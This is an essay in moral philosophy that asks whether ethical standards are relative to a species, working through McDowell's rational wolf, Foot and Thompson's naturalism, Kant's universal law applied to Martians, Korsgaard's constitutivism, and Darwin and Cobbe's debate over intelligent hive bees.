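### What wolves need and what this wolf should do

An ordinary wolf that eats from the kill but never hunts seems to be defective. Hursthouse's scheme implies this, since she judges social animals partly by whether their features help the group to function. Moral Apologetics' *John Hare’s God’s Command, Section 4.4.2* reports that the philosopher John Hare is less sure, because he thinks that whether a trait is adaptive is a contingent matter, which leaves no determinate answer about what makes a good wolf. A pack with plenty of easy prey might do well enough even if one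 or two of its wolves never hunted. Foot has a partial reply, because she separates a trait's role in the evolution of a species from its function in the life its members now lead. McDowell's argument does not depend on who is right, since he can grant that the wolf is defective.

Suppose an older wolf tells the reasoning wolf, "Wolves need to cooperate when they hunt, and you are a wolf." Both statements are true, but it does not follow that *this* wolf needs to cooperate. The first is a natural-historical judgement, like "humans have 32 teeth", from which we cannot infer how many teeth a particular person has. McDowell writes of the "logical impotence" of these judgements, in a passage that Clewell (2011) quotes against Foot in *The Promise and Limits of Natural Normativity in a Neo-Aristotelian Virtue Ethics*.

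The older wolf can repair the inference by using Thompson's rule to conclude that a wolf that does not cooperate is defective. The reasoning wolf may accept that it is defective and still not care, since it has eaten and has avoided being kicked by an elk.

Perhaps the older wolf should appeal to the benefits of hunting together. In *Dialectical Aristotelianism*, Whyman retells the case with a whole pack that acquires reason. He takes McDowell to allow that these wolves have a reason to hunt together if wolves get what they need best that way, though the bare fact that wolves hunt in packs gives them no reason. But what is best for wolves in general may not be best for the idler. Suppose that six wolves make 30 kills in 100 hunts and that five would make 27. If the idler still gets an equal share, it loses a tenth of its food by staying behind and avoids all of the danger.

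The older wolf could also tell the rational wolf that the others are counting on it, which sounds much more fitting. But someone who wants to base the demands of virtue on facts about nature cannot use those demands as premises, as McDowell says explicitly in a passage that Hlobil and Nieswandt quote in *Foot without Achilles’ Heel*. The naturalist who wants such a foundation can therefore offer only facts about nature, which the rational wolf can dismiss.

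The wolf can stand back from its hunger and its urge to grab a share just as easily as from its urge to hunt with the others, so this is not an argument for selfishness. Whyman points out that the wolf could even consider becoming a vegetarian, whatever its stomach is like. It therefore has to defend "because I want the meat" as a reason just as much as "because wolves cooperate". McDowell concludes that once an animal has reason, the nature of its species no longer has unquestioned authority over what it does.

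### Second nature

McDowell thinks that the wolf's question has an answer, but that the naturalist has looked for it in the wrong place. He distinguishes an animal's first nature, which it has by birth and biological growth, from its **second nature**, the dispositions of thought and feeling that it acquires by upbringing. Even a trained dog has a second nature in his sense, though it cannot think critically about the commands it has learned. Human moral education goes further. Schuringa (2022), in *Second Nature, Phronēsis, and Ethical Outlooks*, describes the account that McDowell takes from Aristotle. Children first do good things repeatedly because adults make them do so. Gradually they become able to say why these things are good, and they come to want to do them.

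In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), McDowell argues that a person with such an upbringing has a kind of knowledge. A kind person reliably notices when a situation calls for kindness, and acts for that reason. He contrasts her with a lioness defending her cubs, who is courageous only in a loose sense because she acts from instinct. A reasoning wolf with a good upbringing would presumably see, as the pack set out, that the others' reliance on it was a reason to go too, without needing a premise about wolves. A wolf without that upbringing might know all the same facts and see no reason to go, much as someone who has never learned chess can see where every piece stands but miss the threat to the king.

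Upbringing can also teach a wolf to see reasons that are not there. McDowell accepts that any second nature of this kind will *seem* to its possessor to reveal reasons, and he says that virtue is distinctive because the reasons it reveals are real. To find out whether they are, a thinker has to examine its outlook from within, like Neurath's sailors repairing their ship at sea. McDowell thinks first nature limits the courses that this reflection can intelligibly take. Reasoning wolves would still get cold and hungry, and any sensible outlook of theirs would have to take account of that. But they would have to weigh these facts, which would not by themselves settle what to do.

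### From species to upbringing?

Suppose there are two packs of reasoning wolves. The northern pack teaches its cubs that they owe the others a share of the work. The southern pack teaches its cubs to admire any wolf clever enough to eat without hunting. Wolves in both packs examine what they have learned, and it seems to them to hold up. If a consideration were a reason whenever some upbringing made it look like one, standards would be relative to the pack, and McDowell would only have replaced relativity to the species with relativity to a smaller group.

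He can avoid this result because he holds that the demands of reason exist whether or not anyone recognizes them, so the two packs cannot both be right about what wolves in the same situation have reason to do. His view implies only relativity of access, since a wolf needs a suitable upbringing to see the reasons there are. But if the southern wolves are wrong, they can discover it only by using the judgements that misled them. They may get some evidence from the world, for instance if so many of them stay behind that the hunts begin to fail, but a pack that never had more than one idler at a time might never get that evidence.

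Schuringa says McDowell's insistence that people can scrutinize ethical outlooks only from within inevitably raises the question of relativism. He sets that question aside, but his main argument bears on it. He thinks McDowell conflates two things that upbringing can produce. One is practical wisdom, the ability to discern what matters in a situation, and the other is a particular ethical outlook, such as that of a certain people at a certain time. Schuringa argues that only the outlook varies.

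Schuringa's example comes from the philosopher Jonathan Lear's account of Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow people. In traditional Crow life, courage largely meant success in war, and a central way to show it was "counting coups", which involved claiming enemy territory and being ready to die there. As white people encroached, this kind of warfare ended, and nothing a warrior did could count as a coup any longer. In Lear's reconstruction, Plenty Coups learned from a dream that he should become like the chickadee, a bird that stands for a special kind of listener, and he found a new form of courage in daring to hear difficult messages. Later he recommended a life centred on education. Schuringa thinks the chief's outlook changed almost completely while his practical wisdom stayed the same, and that only this wisdom explains how he could change.

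If Schuringa is right, much of what looks like relativity to upbringing is dependence on circumstances. The same ability to see what matters leads to different acts because different things are at stake. The example is persuasive about the Crow but less helpful with the two packs. Plenty Coups changed his outlook because his world had changed, whereas the northern and southern wolves may hunt the same elk in the same snow. Plenty Coups was also human throughout, so the example leaves open whether practical wisdom would be the same in another species.

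Thompson criticizes McDowell from the opposite direction. In a 2013 lecture that Whyman discusses, he complains that McDowell, like Kant, ends up giving humans the same nature as any other rational beings, whether Martians or wolves. The first worry is that McDowell ties ethics too closely to local upbringing, while Thompson's is that McDowell detaches it from every particular kind of life. I think both worries come from a gap in McDowell's view. He says that upbringing determines which reasons a being can see and that the reasons exist regardless of upbringing, but the wolf case leaves open whether the same reasons exist for wolves and for humans.

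### "What does it matter to me what species I belong to?"

Even if justice makes someone a good human being, why should she care about being one? Foot raises this question herself, and her critics raise it as an objection. Being good of one's kind does not always seem worth caring about. As Hlobil and Nieswandt observe, someone can coherently say, "All these land mines are defective, and this is how they should be."

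Foot's defenders reply that she never tells anyone to aim at being a good human being. Suppose a friend helped Ana get a job. His help is her reason to thank him, and if it is a conclusive reason, it settles what she should do. A philosopher may ask *why* his help counts as a reason, and Foot's answer is about human life. That answer explains Ana's reason but doesn't give her a further reason to thank him. Ana can act on her reason without having heard of Foot's answer, just as someone can draw a valid conclusion in mathematics without being able to prove that the inference is valid.

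On this account, the older wolf made a mistake when it offered the needs of wolves as a reason. It should have said that the others were counting on the reasoning wolf, since the needs of wolves are a matter for philosophers to discuss. If the reasoning wolf grants that it has a conclusive reason to go but still asks why it should, nobody can give it a further reason. Foot says that anyone who asks this is asking for a reason where reasons must have come to an end, because if every reason needed another to support it, no reason would ever be enough.

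In "Why Be a Good Human Being?" (2014), Micah Lott frames the challenge as the question of why human nature, a product of evolution, should have rational authority over people who want reasons for how to live. His view that humans characteristically live by practical reason suggests an answer. On this view, part of being a good human is acting on good reasons, and it makes little sense to ask for a good reason to do that. This meets the challenge but has the problem that Moosavi describes, because the account of human nature now includes the good reasoning it was supposed to explain.

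The wolf can still ask for evidence that the others' reliance really is a reason for it. Hlobil and Nieswandt treat this as a theoretical question, which they think can be answered by describing how a species lives, even if we know such facts only from observation. An explanation of what makes something a reason has to be true, but it need not move anyone to act. An opponent may insist that the standard for reasoning must come from within reasoning itself. Hlobil and Nieswandt reply that this assumes what Foot denies, and they call the result a stalemate. That seems fair. Their distinction between explaining a reason and moving someone to act shows that the objection does not refute Foot, but it leaves open whether the life form really does set the standard.

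Thompson thinks that McDowell has also misread what Foot was trying to do. If she had meant to justify ethics from outside, she would have had to rule out species for which Callicles or Hobbes was right, and on Thompson's reading her theory leaves room for them. He admits that she often *seems* to be offering a justification, which makes McDowell's reading understandable. If Thompson is right, Foot and McDowell agree that nobody can defend justice from a neutral standpoint. Hendley goes further and argues that McDowell needs something like Foot's naturalism to support his own claim that ethical reasons are real. For example, if McDowell says that the northern pack sees real reasons and the southern pack does not, an obvious way for him to support this is to cite facts about how wolves depend on one another.

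### Watson's gangster

In "On the Primacy of Character" (1990), the philosopher Gary Watson asks whether an objective account of human beings can show that a gangster is a bad human being. The gangster is a harder case than the idle wolf, which takes from its pack and gives nothing back. A gangster may be brave, generous to his family and loyal to his partners, and may do his full share of the gang's work.

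Hursthouse's four ends do not clearly count against the gangster. He might live to old age, raise several children and enjoy himself. Whether he contributes to the good functioning of his group depends on which group is meant, because the gang is doing well and the shopkeepers who pay it for protection are not. The naturalist will want to include the shopkeepers. As a claim about how humans live, this is open to dispute, since humans have long formed groups that prey on others. If it is instead a claim about whose interests the gangster has reason to consider, it is already an ethical judgement, and he rejects it.

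The naturalist can still call the gangster a bad human being. When a shopkeeper tells him that the payments are ruining her, he gives this no weight, whereas a human who reasoned soundly would. Foot could say this, and McDowell could say it without referring to humans. But it would not persuade someone who started with no opinion about gangsters and wanted to derive one from the facts about human life.

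Even if the facts did show that the gangster was defective, he could reply, as the wolf did, that he does not mind. According to Hlobil and Nieswandt, Foot accepts that people can understand a moral theory and remain unmoved by it. She thinks that such people are irrational, and that an account of good reasoning does not have to persuade those who reason badly. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that the gangster's indifference counts against her theory, but it does not help anyone who hoped the theory would give him a reason he could not ignore.

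### One question and many possible answers

Thompson has grounds to object to the wolf example itself. He takes practical reason to belong to a life form, so he denies that the same species could lack concepts in one age, acquire them in the next and later lose them, as a society might take up banking and then give it up. If a single wolf began to reason, its reasoning would not be part of how wolves live, so the natural history of wolves would contain no standard for it. Foot therefore need not claim that facts about ordinary wolves determine how this one should reason. If a whole kind of wolf evolved to reason, the relevant facts would be about how *reasoning* wolves live, including what they treat as reasons. McDowell's wolf could still ask why it should care about those facts, but Foot's defenders already have a reply.

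Hursthouse's point that humans can change how they live also limits what we can learn from a natural history. Clewell uses her remark that "there is no knowing what we can do from what we do do" against Foot's suggestion that humans need a larynx suited to speech. He argues that a person who cannot speak may flourish, and may even prefer her life to one without the disability. The example shows that humans can replace a means that once looked necessary, but since a person who signs still has a language, it doesn't show that they can do without the end that means served. Reasoning wolves might likewise give up hunting and keep sheep, but they would still depend on one another to guard the flock.

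This freedom to reflect does not imply that all rational beings would reach the same conclusions. A reasoning wolf and a reasoning tiger could both ask, "Why should I do this?" The wolf would have a pack to consider and the tiger, which lives alone, would not, but this is only a difference in circumstances. If a neighbour came to rely on the tiger, the tiger could stand back from its impulses and ask whether this gave it a reason to help, but being able to ask would not determine the answer.

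An argument for a universal ethics also needs the premise that the standard for what we have reason to do comes from reason itself, as Kant believed. McDowell's example of the rational wolf does not establish this. Hlobil and Nieswandt, who think the standard comes from the life form, imagine that evolution had produced a slightly different species, human*. They argue that each actual human is essentially human, so the human standard necessarily applies to her, whatever she wants. A human* could have had a different standard, so it could step back from its impulses as far as any human can and still find that it had different reasons.

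## Kant's inhabitants of other planets and a law for every rational being

Kant held that a single moral law binds every being that can reason, on any planet. He also wondered throughout his career what other rational beings there might be. Herrero Olivera (2021) discusses this theme in three of Kant's works, from an early book on astronomy to the late *Anthropology*. Kant speculates most boldly in the early book, *Universal Natural History and Theory of the Heavens* (1755). He concludes there that most of the planets have inhabitants and that the rest will have them one day, and he tries to work out what these inhabitants are like.

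Kant holds that human thought depends on the body's nerves and fluids. He blames their coarseness for both error and vice, because clear thinking tires people and they soon give in to their senses again. Planets farther from the sun receive less heat, so he infers that their inhabitants must be made of lighter, more elastic material that even a weak sun can keep in motion. Their minds should therefore be quicker and clearer. Jupiter turns once in ten hours, and a human there would hardly have time to sleep, dress and eat. Kant supposes that Jupiter's inhabitants get at least as much done in five hours of daylight as humans do in twelve. He places humans in the middle of the scale and quotes Alexander Pope's lines about superior beings who look on Newton as people look on an ape.

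Near the end, in what he calls a digression into fantasy, Kant suggests that perhaps those who live on the outer planets are too wise to sin, and those on the inner planets are too bound to matter to be responsible for what they do. Only Earth and perhaps Mars would then lie in the dangerous middle, where beings can sin and are responsible for it. He includes Mars so that humans will have company. He leaves the question to anyone more confident about things that nobody can prove.

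In Kant's 1755 account, the inhabitants of different planets differ in how well they can do what is right, and in whether they are responsible at all. Kant never considers that what is right might differ too. He judges everyone by the same standard, which humans meet poorly and a Saturnian who never sins would meet perfectly. But he gives no reason there for using a single standard, and a relativist could ask why moral standards should not depend on the matter on each planet if minds depend on it so heavily.

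### From "you ought not to lie" to a law for all rational beings

Thirty years later, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant gave a reason. He begins with what he takes everyone to believe about duty, that the command not to lie does not hold merely for humans, "as though other rational beings did not have to heed it". The command also holds whatever the agent wants, which makes it what Kant calls a **categorical imperative**. Someone who no longer cares about the roof, by contrast, can ignore a hypothetical imperative such as "fetch a ladder if you want to mend the roof".

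A moral command holds without conditions, so it cannot rest on a fact about human beings that might have been otherwise. If the duty not to lie rested on humans' sympathy for one another, for example, it would hold only on the condition that they have sympathy. Setting aside everything peculiar to humans leaves the ability to reason and act on principles, which is what Kant means by having a will. If unconditional duties have a ground, it must be this ability, which all rational beings share.

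Kant finds the content of the law in the same way. A hypothetical imperative gets its content from some aim. Without any aim, a command can require only that the agent's maxim, the principle he acts on, be fit to serve as a law. The resulting universal law test permits someone to act only on a maxim that he could at the same time will to be a law for everyone.

The weak point in Kant's argument is the word "unconditional", which can mean that a requirement applies whatever an agent wants or that it applies whatever kind of being the agent is. Ordinary beliefs about duty strongly support the first claim, since nobody excuses a liar for not caring about honesty. But neo-Aristotelians accept that claim too, since they apply the human standard to every human, whatever he wants. For duty to bind Martians, Kant also needs the second claim, and his main support for it is his remark that the prohibition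 on lying does not apply only to humans. Many people would agree with the remark, but they have never had to test it.

Kant also argues that a principle derived from the special make-up of humans can only be one that they are *inclined* to follow, whereas duty would direct them even against all their inclinations. This is a good argument against someone who rests morality on feeling, as Hume does, but it is less effective against Thompson, for whom a natural standard is not an inclination.

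Kant says he has shown what a categorical imperative would have to contain if duty is not an empty idea, but has not yet proved that there is one. A relativist could agree with him up to this point and conclude that nobody has duties in Kant's sense, though humans have duties of a human kind.

### A Martian's false promise

Kant's best-known example is a man who borrows money and promises to repay it, knowing he never will. Suppose a Martian needs its roof mended before a storm. It asks a neighbour for help and promises to help with the neighbour's roof tomorrow, though it does not intend to. Its maxim is "When I need help, I will get it by promising something I do not mean to give."

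If every Martian in need acted on this maxim as regularly as if it were a law of nature, Kant thinks that nobody would believe such promises and that people would laugh at them as empty pretence. So the Martian could not get its roof mended by making one. The maxim fails the test because the Martian is trying to will both a false promise as its means of getting help and a world in which this means does not work.

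This reasoning depends on several facts about Martian life, though not on the human life form. Martians must need things that they cannot get alone, or this Martian would have no motive to promise anything. They must be able to commit themselves to a future action, so they must expect to be around tomorrow and to remember today. They must also be able to hide their intentions. In the *Anthropology*, Kant imagines rational beings on another planet who can think only aloud, awake or asleep. If Martians were like that, this one would reveal its plan by thinking of it. Finally, Martians must learn from being deceived.

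This last fact matters most. Suppose that Martians by nature believe every promise, however often they have been let down. If all of them made false promises when in need, promising would survive. The neighbour would mend the roof, get nothing in return and still believe the next promise, so a false promise would still get the Martian what he needed in the imagined world.

Kant also asks whether the Martian could *will* such a world, even if one is possible. The Martian would sometimes be the victim and lose help it needed, which probably rules the maxim out for most Martians. But this reason depends on how much they need from one another and how much a false promise harms them, which are again facts about their lives.

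All this is still a matter of circumstances. Unlike the empty formula "act as a good member of your kind acts", the universal law test lets anyone who knows the facts about Martians reach a verdict and explain why the verdict is less straightforward for the trusting Martians.

### One principle and many duties

Kant builds this division into his theory. He writes that morals need anthropology for their application to human beings, but that philosophers must first set out the principles without it, and he compares this with the difference between pure and applied mathematics. In the later *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797–98), as his English editor notes, he now included in the metaphysics itself principles of application drawn from the particular nature of human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* describes the system he had in mind as one of a priori principles,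 which do not rest on experience, that apply the categorical imperative to human persons in all times and cultures. Between the supreme principle and particular cases, then, are duties that all humans have partly because of what humans are like. A *Metaphysics of Morals* for Martians would have to be different, even with the same supreme principle.

This two-level view is the best reply a universalist has, because it lets him accept most of the relativist's examples. Kant describes a prosperous man who wishes others no harm but refuses to help them. The man cannot will that everyone live this way, since he may one day need love and sympathy himself. If the members of some species could never need anything from one another, the argument would not apply to them, and they might have no duty to help, though they would still be under the same law.

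Kant's other examples also rely on natural facts, though less obviously. He argues that suicide from self-love is wrong because the function of self-love is to further life, so a nature in which it led to death would contradict itself. This claim about what a feeling is for resembles Foot's claim about the peacock's tail, and it might be false of Martians. Kant also says that a rational being necessarily wills the development of all its faculties, and he contrasts this with the idle life he attributes to South Sea Islanders. Here he seems to have mistaken a European preference for a demand of reason. The two-level view does not prevent this mistake, since a philosopher can always put a local preference on the wrong level.

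The variation is greatest for a **holy will**, such as God's, which by its nature always wills what reason requires. The same objective law holds for a holy will as for a human one, but imperatives do not, and Kant says that "the *ought* is out of place here". There is no point in commanding a being to do what it does anyway. So Kant thinks the moral law is universal but obligation is not, because obligation is the form the law takes for beings whose inclinations can lead them away from it. The Saturnians of 1755, who are too wise to sin, would come close to having no obligations. If Aristotle's gods had holy wills and took deposits, they would return them without having a duty to.

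The kind of species Callicles describes is much harder for the two-level view to handle. Suppose that Martians rely on one another's promises and learn from being deceived, but that the best reasoners among them, by Martian standards, despise justice and lie whenever it benefits them. This case includes all the facts used in the roof example. Kant has to say that these Martians reason badly, while Thompson allows that they might reason well. More facts about how the Martians live would not settle this, because Kant and Thompson disagree about whether a species can have its own standard at all.

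### Korsgaard and the Martian that declines to be an agent

A Calliclean Martian may ask why it should care whether Kant thinks it reasons badly. The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard has given the best-known modern answer. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she begins with the ability to question one's own impulses, which the rational wolf also acquires. A being with this ability needs a reason to act on an impulse, and it finds reasons in the descriptions under which it values itself, for example as a parent or a friend. It can give up many of these practical identities, but not its need to have some, because this need comes from being reflective. Korsgaard argues that anyone who acts for reasons must therefore value this reflective nature, both in themselves and in others.

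In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard argues that an agent makes itself an agent by acting on principles. When a creature merely gives way to its strongest impulse, something happens in it, but it does not act. She compares the principles of practical reason with the standards for a house. A builder whose house lets in the rain has built a bad house, not adopted a different standard for houses. If she is right, anyone who knows that the Martian acts at all knows that the norms of action apply to it, whatever its life form.

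David Enoch objects in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006) that a being could decline to be an agent in this sense. The Martian could say that it is happy to be a "shmagent", a being much like an agent but without whatever aim Korsgaard considers essential to agency. It still plans, mends roofs and achieves its goals. Enoch compares agency with chess. Even if playing chess requires aiming at checkmate, that requirement gives someone a reason to aim at checkmate only if he has a reason to play. Likewise, the norms of agency give the Martian reasons only if it has a reason to be an agent.

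Korsgaard's side replies that agency is not optional, an argument Luca Ferrero develops in "Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency" (2009). A chess player can leave the board and consider whether to keep playing, but nobody can stop being an agent while considering whether to be one, because thinking about what to do is already an exercise of agency. A Martian who asks for a reason to be an agent is therefore already acting as one. Enoch answers that being unable to leave a game gives a player no reason to follow its rules.

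Ferrero's reply is strong against a Martian that argues with philosophers, but it does not apply to one that lies to its neighbours and never asks for a reason. It is also unclear how much "agent" is supposed to mean. Deligiorgi (2019), in *Moral Natural Norms*, objects that someone could constitute herself on non-moral principles and still be an agent. She might always act with some good in view without caring about a specifically moral good. Korsgaard sometimes seems to answer that deep enough reflection will lead to morality, but Deligiorgi thinks this has yet to be shown.

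The case of the Calliclean Martian combines the two objections. If agency requires respect for the moral law, the Martian is not an agent, and the norms of agency do not apply to it. If agency requires only acting on principles, the Martian is an agent, but nothing yet follows about justice. Korsgaard would probably say that the Martian is still an agent, though a defective one, just as a leaking house is still a house. But a windowless garden shed is not a defective house, so she would need to show that the Martian's conduct is a bad case of human-style agency rather than a good case of something else.

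### Can anyone know how every possible being must reason?

Kant holds that the universal law test applies wherever in nature thought guides action, and Thompson regards this as an extreme thing to claim to know in advance. He compares practical reason with language. Every possible language must have ways of referring to things and saying something about them, but perhaps not every language needs a word for "I", even if a *human* language without one would be defective. Similarly, he thinks the idea of practical reason includes reasoning about means but not acting on considerations of justice.

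Kant agrees that the principle of willing the means is already contained in the idea of willing an end, which is why he calls it analytic. He also says explicitly that the categorical imperative is not contained in the idea of a rational will. He calls it a synthetic a priori proposition, one that joins two ideas necessarily although neither contains the other. Kant can therefore accept that someone can form the idea of a practical reasoner without thinking of justice. He still has to explain how anyone could know that there is such a necessary connection, and he admits that this is very hard to do.

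A passage in Kant's *Anthropology*, quoted by Asla (2017), makes the difficulty worse. Kant denies that anyone can state the character of the human species, because this would require comparing humans with rational beings from elsewhere, and humans have met none. If humans cannot tell what is peculiar to them among rational beings, it is unclear how they can be sure that the moral law is not peculiar to them. Kant would presumably answer that they know the law to be necessary, and that no study of human nature could have taught them this. Yet a standard that belonged to the human life form might well strike every human as necessary too.

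Deligiorgi thinks Thompson has misunderstood why Kant turns away from human nature. In Thompson's view, Kant finds the concept *human* too impure and empirical for ethics. Deligiorgi points instead to a practical worry that Kant describes. People know what duty requires but feel strong inclinations against it, so they begin to bargain and to doubt whether duty is so strict. They then need to know what gives moral demands their authority.

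Deligiorgi argues that Foot cannot explain why someone *ought* to do what is good in a human life. The natural history of humans may supply an account of that good, but norms on Foot's account are only ways of achieving it. Kant also considers natural functions. In the *Groundwork* he asks what nature gave humans reason for, and argues that instinct would have been a better guide to happiness. According to Deligiorgi, he can accept natural goodness and still think it is the wrong kind of goodness for morality. She adds that the human form of life could have evolved without any concern for moral goodness, so nothing in that form of life makes morality necessary.

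The complaint about means and ends seems hasty, since Foot's account of human life explains why a promise is a reason without making keeping it a means. The point about evolution is true, but Thompson can accept it, since it is an objection only for someone who already believes that morality must be necessary for every rational being.

Deligiorgi also acknowledges that Kant does not supply the ground of the moral law. On her reading, he treats that ground as a basic "fact of reason" and describes how the law depends on it. Thompson thinks Foot's view rests on something similar, so both sides take it as basic that justice gives people reasons. They disagree about whether this is a fact about reason or about human life, and it would look the same to a human either way.

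Her answer to Thompson about the Martians is more original. She accepts that talk of "all rational beings" can sound like "ethical empire building", as if Kant wanted to have a law ready for any visitors. But nobody can tell who is rational just by looking. She reads the universal law as a demand on humans not to assume that they already know who belongs to their moral community, and she notes that they have wronged many whom they did not count as their own. This is a good reason for humans to approach Martians with an open mind. It gives no support to the claim that a Martian who deceives another Martian has reasoned badly, which is what Kant needed. (What would make humans and Martians answerable to each other is a separate question, to which Kantians have given their own answers.)

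### What remains without the human facts

Kant's law would hold for a solitary rational being that needed nothing and never went wrong, but the being would not have to do anything differently. If there were other beings it could help or harm, and it had inclinations that could lead it astray, the law would forbid it to make an exception of itself. Kant thinks that people who break a duty want everyone else to keep the law while they make a small exception for themselves, so they do not want their own maxim to become a universal law. Any reasoner could understand this criticism, whatever its life form.

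How much the criticism rules out depends on what the being will accept from others. A Martian that lies to the weak but accepts being lied to when it is weak is not asking for an exception. Kant can reply that no being with needs could will such a law. That is very plausible for a human, but the Martian may prefer a dangerous life with a chance of great success to a safe and honest one.

Kant's English editor thinks the test can disqualify maxims but cannot by itself establish a positive duty such as keeping promises. He points out that in the *Metaphysics of Morals* Kant uses the test only for the duty to help others. Kant derives the other fifteen ethical duties on his list from a second formulation of the moral law, which requires people to treat humanity in anyone as an end in itself and never merely as a means. "Humanity" here means rational nature, which Martians also have.

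This formulation gives a clearer verdict about the trusting Martians. The Martian with the leaking roof uses its neighbour merely as a means, however readily the neighbour will believe the next promise. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant says that a liar also wrongs himself, by using his own power to communicate as a mere means. Both verdicts require much less information about Martian life than the universal law test does. But they require a larger premise, that every rational being must treat rational nature as an end, which a Calliclean Martian would reject. Korsgaard tries to prove this premise with her argument from agency.

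Even if that attempt fails, Kant's principle may apply widely in practice. The roof example required Martians who depend on one another, remember, can hide their intentions and learn from being deceived. None of these traits is especially human, and a species that lived by exchanging help would probably have all of them. Its members could therefore have the same reasons as humans to object to false promises, whether or not reason alone requires them to care.

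## Darwin's hive bees and moralities with a different evolution

A species that lived by exchanging help could hardly do without some rule against false promises, but other social animals have evolved to live very differently. In a honeybee colony, the queen lays nearly all the eggs, her daughters do the work, and her sons, the drones, do little except mate. The workers get rid of the drones when the colony no longer needs them. Charles Darwin writes in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if humans grew up under exactly the conditions of hive bees, unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

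### What Darwin claims

Darwin mainly wants to explain where conscience comes from. He thinks it highly probable that any animal with marked social instincts would inevitably acquire a moral sense once its intellect was about as developed as a human's. The social instincts make an animal enjoy the company of its group, sympathize with its members and do things for them. With a developed intellect, the animal also keeps remembering its past actions. Hunger and anger are strong for a while but hard to recall afterwards, whereas the social instinct is always present. So an animal that satisfied its hunger in a way that harmed a companion remembers what it did, no longer feels the hunger, and feels dissatisfied with itself. Language lets the group say how each member ought to act, and habit strengthens the tendency to obey.

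In this account, the lasting instinct need not be kind. Suppose a worker bee with a human intellect lets a drone escape because she is tired. The next day her tiredness has passed but her instinct to kill drones has not, and the memory makes her miserable. Darwin says an "inward monitor" would tell such an animal which impulse it ought to have followed. He compares the moral sense with the sense of beauty, which various animals have although they admire very different things.

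Darwin therefore claims that intelligent social animals would all have a moral sense, but not all the same one. Both claims are about what such animals would feel and believe. He does not ask whether the bees would be right, and he later suggests that the word "ought" merely implies awareness of a rule of conduct, whatever its origin.

Darwin also moves from humans who live like bees to bees that think like humans, as if the two cases were the same. The difference doesn't affect his explanation, which applies to any social animal, but it would matter a great deal for Thompson. Humans raised in a hive would still have the human life form and might reason badly by its standard, whereas thinking bees could have a standard of their own.

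### Cobbe's compass

Frances Power Cobbe, an Irish moral philosopher and campaigner who knew Darwin, protested in the same year in "Darwinism in Morals", which Stone reprints in *Frances Power Cobbe*. She concedes that people who believe in an immutable morality don't think any physical act is immutably right, only principles such as benevolence and truth. She compares ethics with geometry. A triangle has half the area of a rectangle with the same base and height, but someone still has to measure a particular field to find out whether the theorem applies to it. Similarly, people know by intuition that they should love their neighbours, but they can learn what a neighbour needs only from experience. In a world where nobody needed food, there would be no duty to feed the hungry.

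Cobbe accepts, as Kant does, that duties depend on circumstances, and says she would not disagree with Darwin if he meant only that. She takes him to mean that the bees' *principles* would be different or even reversed, which is relativity of standards. She cannot count the workers' killing of the drones as benevolence. If a conscience could approve of the killing as firmly as human conscience condemns it, she thinks, conscience is like a compass "equally trustworthy whether it point north, south, east or west". Right and wrong would then exist only in people's minds. She also has a worry close to Hume's, that God's moral code might allow cruelty and injustice.

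Cobbe also attacks Darwin's explanation of conscience. In her experience, people who have injured someone usually dislike him more afterwards, and affection returns only at the end of repentance. She imagines two accidents at sea. In one, a person causes a friend's death while trying to save him, and in the other, the person withholds the means of safety out of jealousy. The first leads to regret and the second to remorse, and Cobbe thinks Darwin has explained neither remorse nor the sense of having broken a law. If she is right, the worker bee who spared a drone might feel uneasy without having a conscience. Darwin replied in his second edition (1874) that he could find no definition of remorse that made it more than overwhelming repentance. This does not really answer her example, because the two cases differ in what the person thinks they have done, not just in how bad they feel.

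Cobbe's historical evidence is weaker. She says that many peoples have killed infants or the old because it was useful, but that nobody has reported them feeling proud of having done a duty. Darwin's second edition includes a case that counts against her. A magistrate in West Australia knew a man who, after his wife died of disease, felt he owed it to her to spear a woman of a distant tribe. The magistrate threatened him with prison for life, and for months the man grew thin and could not rest. He then disappeared for more than a year and came back in excellent health, and his other wife said he had killed a woman. Cobbe could answer that he was acting on a familiar principle of loyalty and a false belief that his wife's spirit was haunting him. That is plausible, but it makes her claim hard to test, since one can find a familiar principle behind almost any custom.

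### A superior bee

Darwin first answered Cobbe through his wife, in a letter of 14 April 1871 (*From Emma Darwin to F. P. Cobbe*). She wrote that he thought the principle of acting for the good of the community would still govern the intelligent bees. Darwin made the same point that day in *To John Morley*. Morley, a critic, had read the example in nearly the opposite way from Cobbe, as showing how deeply the foundations of morality lie in the conditions of social life.

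The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick also thought that Cobbe had misunderstood Darwin. According to Stone's summary of his 1872 review, Sidgwick took Darwin to mean only that different actions would promote the general happiness in different circumstances. But Sidgwick added that "a superior bee" would surely aspire to a milder solution of the population question. This contradicts Darwin, because it implies that a developed intellect would change what the bees did and not merely give them a conscience about it.

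Darwin answered both critics in a footnote to the second edition. He told Sidgwick that many human societies had controlled their population by killing girls, among other means, so he doubted that the bee's method would be any milder. He told Cobbe that the bees had acquired their instincts for the good of the community, even if acting on them injured individuals. In 1883 Cobbe still refused to retract her judgement that his doctrine, if people generally accepted it, would sound "the knell of the virtue of mankind".

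### Do bees and humans share a principle?

Darwin's answer to Cobbe depends on whether the good of the community is also the basic principle of human morality, and he suggests that it might be. He defines the general good of a social species as raising as many members as possible to be strong, healthy and fully developed, given the conditions they live in. He recommends the same standard for humans and other social animals, though he expects it would need some limits in human politics.

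This principle gives specific guidance, unlike "act as a good member of your kind acts". Suppose that a hive has enough honey to keep 10,000 bees through the winter, and that it contains 10,000 workers and 500 drones, which the queen can replace in spring. Anyone who knows this can conclude from Darwin's standard that the hive should get rid of the drones, without first asking what bees approve of. If humans have the same basic principle, the bees differ from them only in their circumstances.

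But most people would not apply this principle to one another. If a polar station had 105 people and food for 100, and five of them did no work, the others might cut everyone's rations or draw lots, but few people would think it a duty to kill the five for being idle. Humans seem to have a further principle about what one may do to an individual, and it can conflict with the good of the group. Intelligent bees without such a principle would have different standards, as Cobbe feared. In his letter to Morley, Darwin describes the bees' principle as acting for the good of *all* the members of the community, but the drones are also members, and being killed does not benefit them.

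Greg Priest explains on the blog of the *Journal of the History of Ideas* that, in Darwin's view, the moral codes of different species would diverge because their social and physical environments differ. This is compatible with either reading of Darwin's bee example, because an environment can change what a fixed principle requires and, over many generations, which principles a species finds compelling.

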